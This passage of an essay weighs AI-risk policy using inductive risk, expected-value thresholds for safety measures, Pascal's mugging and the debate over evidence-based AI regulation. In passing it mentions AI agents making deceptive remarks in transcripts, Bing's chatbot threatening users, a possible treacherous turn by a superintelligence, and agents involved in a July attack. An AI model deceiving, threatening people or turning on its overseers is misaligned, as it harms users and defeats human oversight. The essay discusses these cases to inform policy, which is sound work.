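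Heather Douglas later pointed out that the same choices arise well before anyone reports a result. Pathologists who examined slides of rat livers from a 1978 experiment on the chemical dioxin disagreed about how many contained tumours. If a pathologist counts every doubtful slide as a tumour, regulators may restrict a chemical that is less dangerous than they think, but if she counts none, people may get cancer. Anyone who reads transcripts of AI agents must likewise decide whether to classify an ambiguous remark as deception. An investigator can't avoid this choice by being careful, but she can say which rule she used and how the totals would change under another.

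Because of inductive risk, we should require less evidence for a warning about a worse disaster. This lower standard doesn't make the disaster any more probable. Someone may reasonably support precautions against a superintelligence while thinking the threat claim is false.

### A threshold for action

A short calculation shows how the standard depends on the stakes. Let a safety measure cost 1, and let it halve the chance of a disaster that would cost 100. If the disaster has probability *p*, the measure saves 50*p* on average, so it is worth its cost when *p* is above 2%. In general:

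threshold = cost of the measure / (share of the risk removed × loss)

The 2% threshold lies between the tournament's two medians. At the AI experts' 3%, the measure saves 1.5 on average and is worth buying. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it saves only 0.19 and isn't. In this case the quarrel over numbers matters, but different assumptions can make it irrelevant:

| Loss | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | AI experts (3%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) |
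|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Half | 2% | Act | Don't act |
| 1,000 | Half | 0.2% | Act | Act |
| 100 | A tenth | 10% | Don't act | Don't act |

Two people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of eight can therefore agree about many policies. Support for a policy also depends on what people expect it to do, so two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, no probability of extinction would be high enough to justify restrictions as a way to prevent it.

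One of their readers thought the more basic problem with estimates of doom was that a single figure for the total risk doesn't show how much difference a measure would make, which is what a minister needs to know. Climate scientists can compare a world with a carbon tax to one without it. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies already work on making their systems do what customers want, and it is hard to say what would happen if nobody tried to make them safe. The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far, because a minister can still ask how a specific rule, such as a limit on letting AI agents use the internet, would have changed a specific incident.

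The threat claim is much stronger than a precaution requires. If superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving in the relevant period, the total risk passes the 2% threshold when the chance of disaster after its arrival is only about 7%. A government could therefore adopt the measure while believing that a superintelligence would probably be harmless.

The loss does not have to be extinction, either. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that the debate has focused on human extinction at the expense of more likely catastrophes, and that an AI-assisted nuclear war would be unthinkable even if billions survived. It recommends examining each path to disaster and the assumptions behind it. This is sensible and produces numbers that people can check, such as how often a control system fails. But like Carlsmith's calculation, it leaves out any path that nobody has described, and that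 omission matters more for a superintelligence than for a criminal using a chatbot.

### When the stakes are enormous

The threshold falls as the possible loss rises, and some philosophers count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss. If that raised the loss from 100 to ten trillion, the measure would be worth taking at a probability of two in ten trillion, a threshold that almost any frightening story would meet. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. They fear that such reasoning would make preventing extinction everyone's top priority forever.

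Bostrom has described the same difficulty himself. In his story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a vast reward. The mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little Pascal trusts him.

At such tiny probabilities, we can't use the size of the stakes to decide whether to restrict AI, because restricting it might also cause extinction. It might delay a vaccine that an AI would have designed, or leave the field to a more reckless government, and each of these stories surely has a chance above the threshold of two in ten trillion. We therefore need evidence about whether restricting AI is more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it. But no one can reliably estimate probabilities that small, because the chance of an error in the argument is much larger than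 the estimate itself.

The case for precaution doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or future generations. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk of extinction would justify drastic measures, so they stress that nobody has shown the risk to be 1% rather than 0.01%. Even a 0.01% risk means 800,000 expected deaths, which is enough to justify a good deal of inexpensive research but not obviously enough to stop an industry that might save more lives than that.

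The follow-up essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* accepts this kind of calculation for pandemics. A 2019 official report warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy, and estimated that preparing properly would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. Five per cent of the world's output was then over four trillion dollars. If preparation halved the damage, it would pay for itself if the chance of such a pandemic were about 0.7% a year, even without counting the lives saved. Influenza killed on that scale in 1918, so one such pandemic a century is at least a defensible starting estimate.

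Narayanan and Kapoor reject the same reasoning for extinction by AI. The arithmetic is identical, so the difference must be that AI has no counterpart to the 1918 pandemic. They add that warnings of extinction draw attention away from dangers with better evidence, and observe that Coxon's resignation attracted far more coverage than the July attack on Hugging Face. Such warnings may have that effect on newspapers, but a government can pay attention to both kinds of danger, and investigating the agents in the July attack would help with both.

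### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report, which describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, it may arrive too late to be useful.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. That same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before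 governments adopt "highly committal policy".

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the fault without publishing what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers, because a court might later read the records. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and companies that would have to obey the rules pay for much of the research.

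Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule about nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules at once. They list 15 such rules, including registering the largest models, reporting serious incidents, giving independent assessors access and protecting whistleblowers.

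The threshold calculation supports them. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the measure that cost 1 wasn't worth buying. Suppose a reporting rule costs 0.05 and, in 40% of the cases heading for disaster, gives warning in time to adopt the measure. Adopting it then would prevent half the loss of 100 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 49. The rule is therefore worth 0.0038 × 0.4 × 49, or about 0.07, which is more than it costs. It would stop being worthwhile if it also raised false alarms in more than about 2% of the harmless cases, since each would lead to a needless measure. Apart from the 0.38%, these figures are invented, but they show why someone who thinks the danger too improbable to justify restrictions might still accept the cost of gathering more evidence.

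Much depends on the 40%. Reporting rules would not protect against a treacherous turn that came without warning, so people who most fear one have the least reason to be satisfied with process rules alone.

Casper and colleagues are less persuasive when they compare calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a doctor told Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and lawmakers' objections to the California bill sound much the same. But the doctor was wrong because strong evidence already existed. A year earlier, the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has a comparable body of evidence about superintelligence. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had business affiliations that it didn't disclose. That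 is a good reason to read the article carefully, but the missing disclosures don't make its argument wrong.

The two sides have always agreed more than their tone suggests. The 2024 article called for registering models and reporting incidents, though it left the government's role vague. In a new version published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors argued that policy should follow the evidence and also speed up its production. The two sides still disagree about whether companies should have to produce evidence. OpenAI voluntarily let outside investigators read its agents' records after the July attack.
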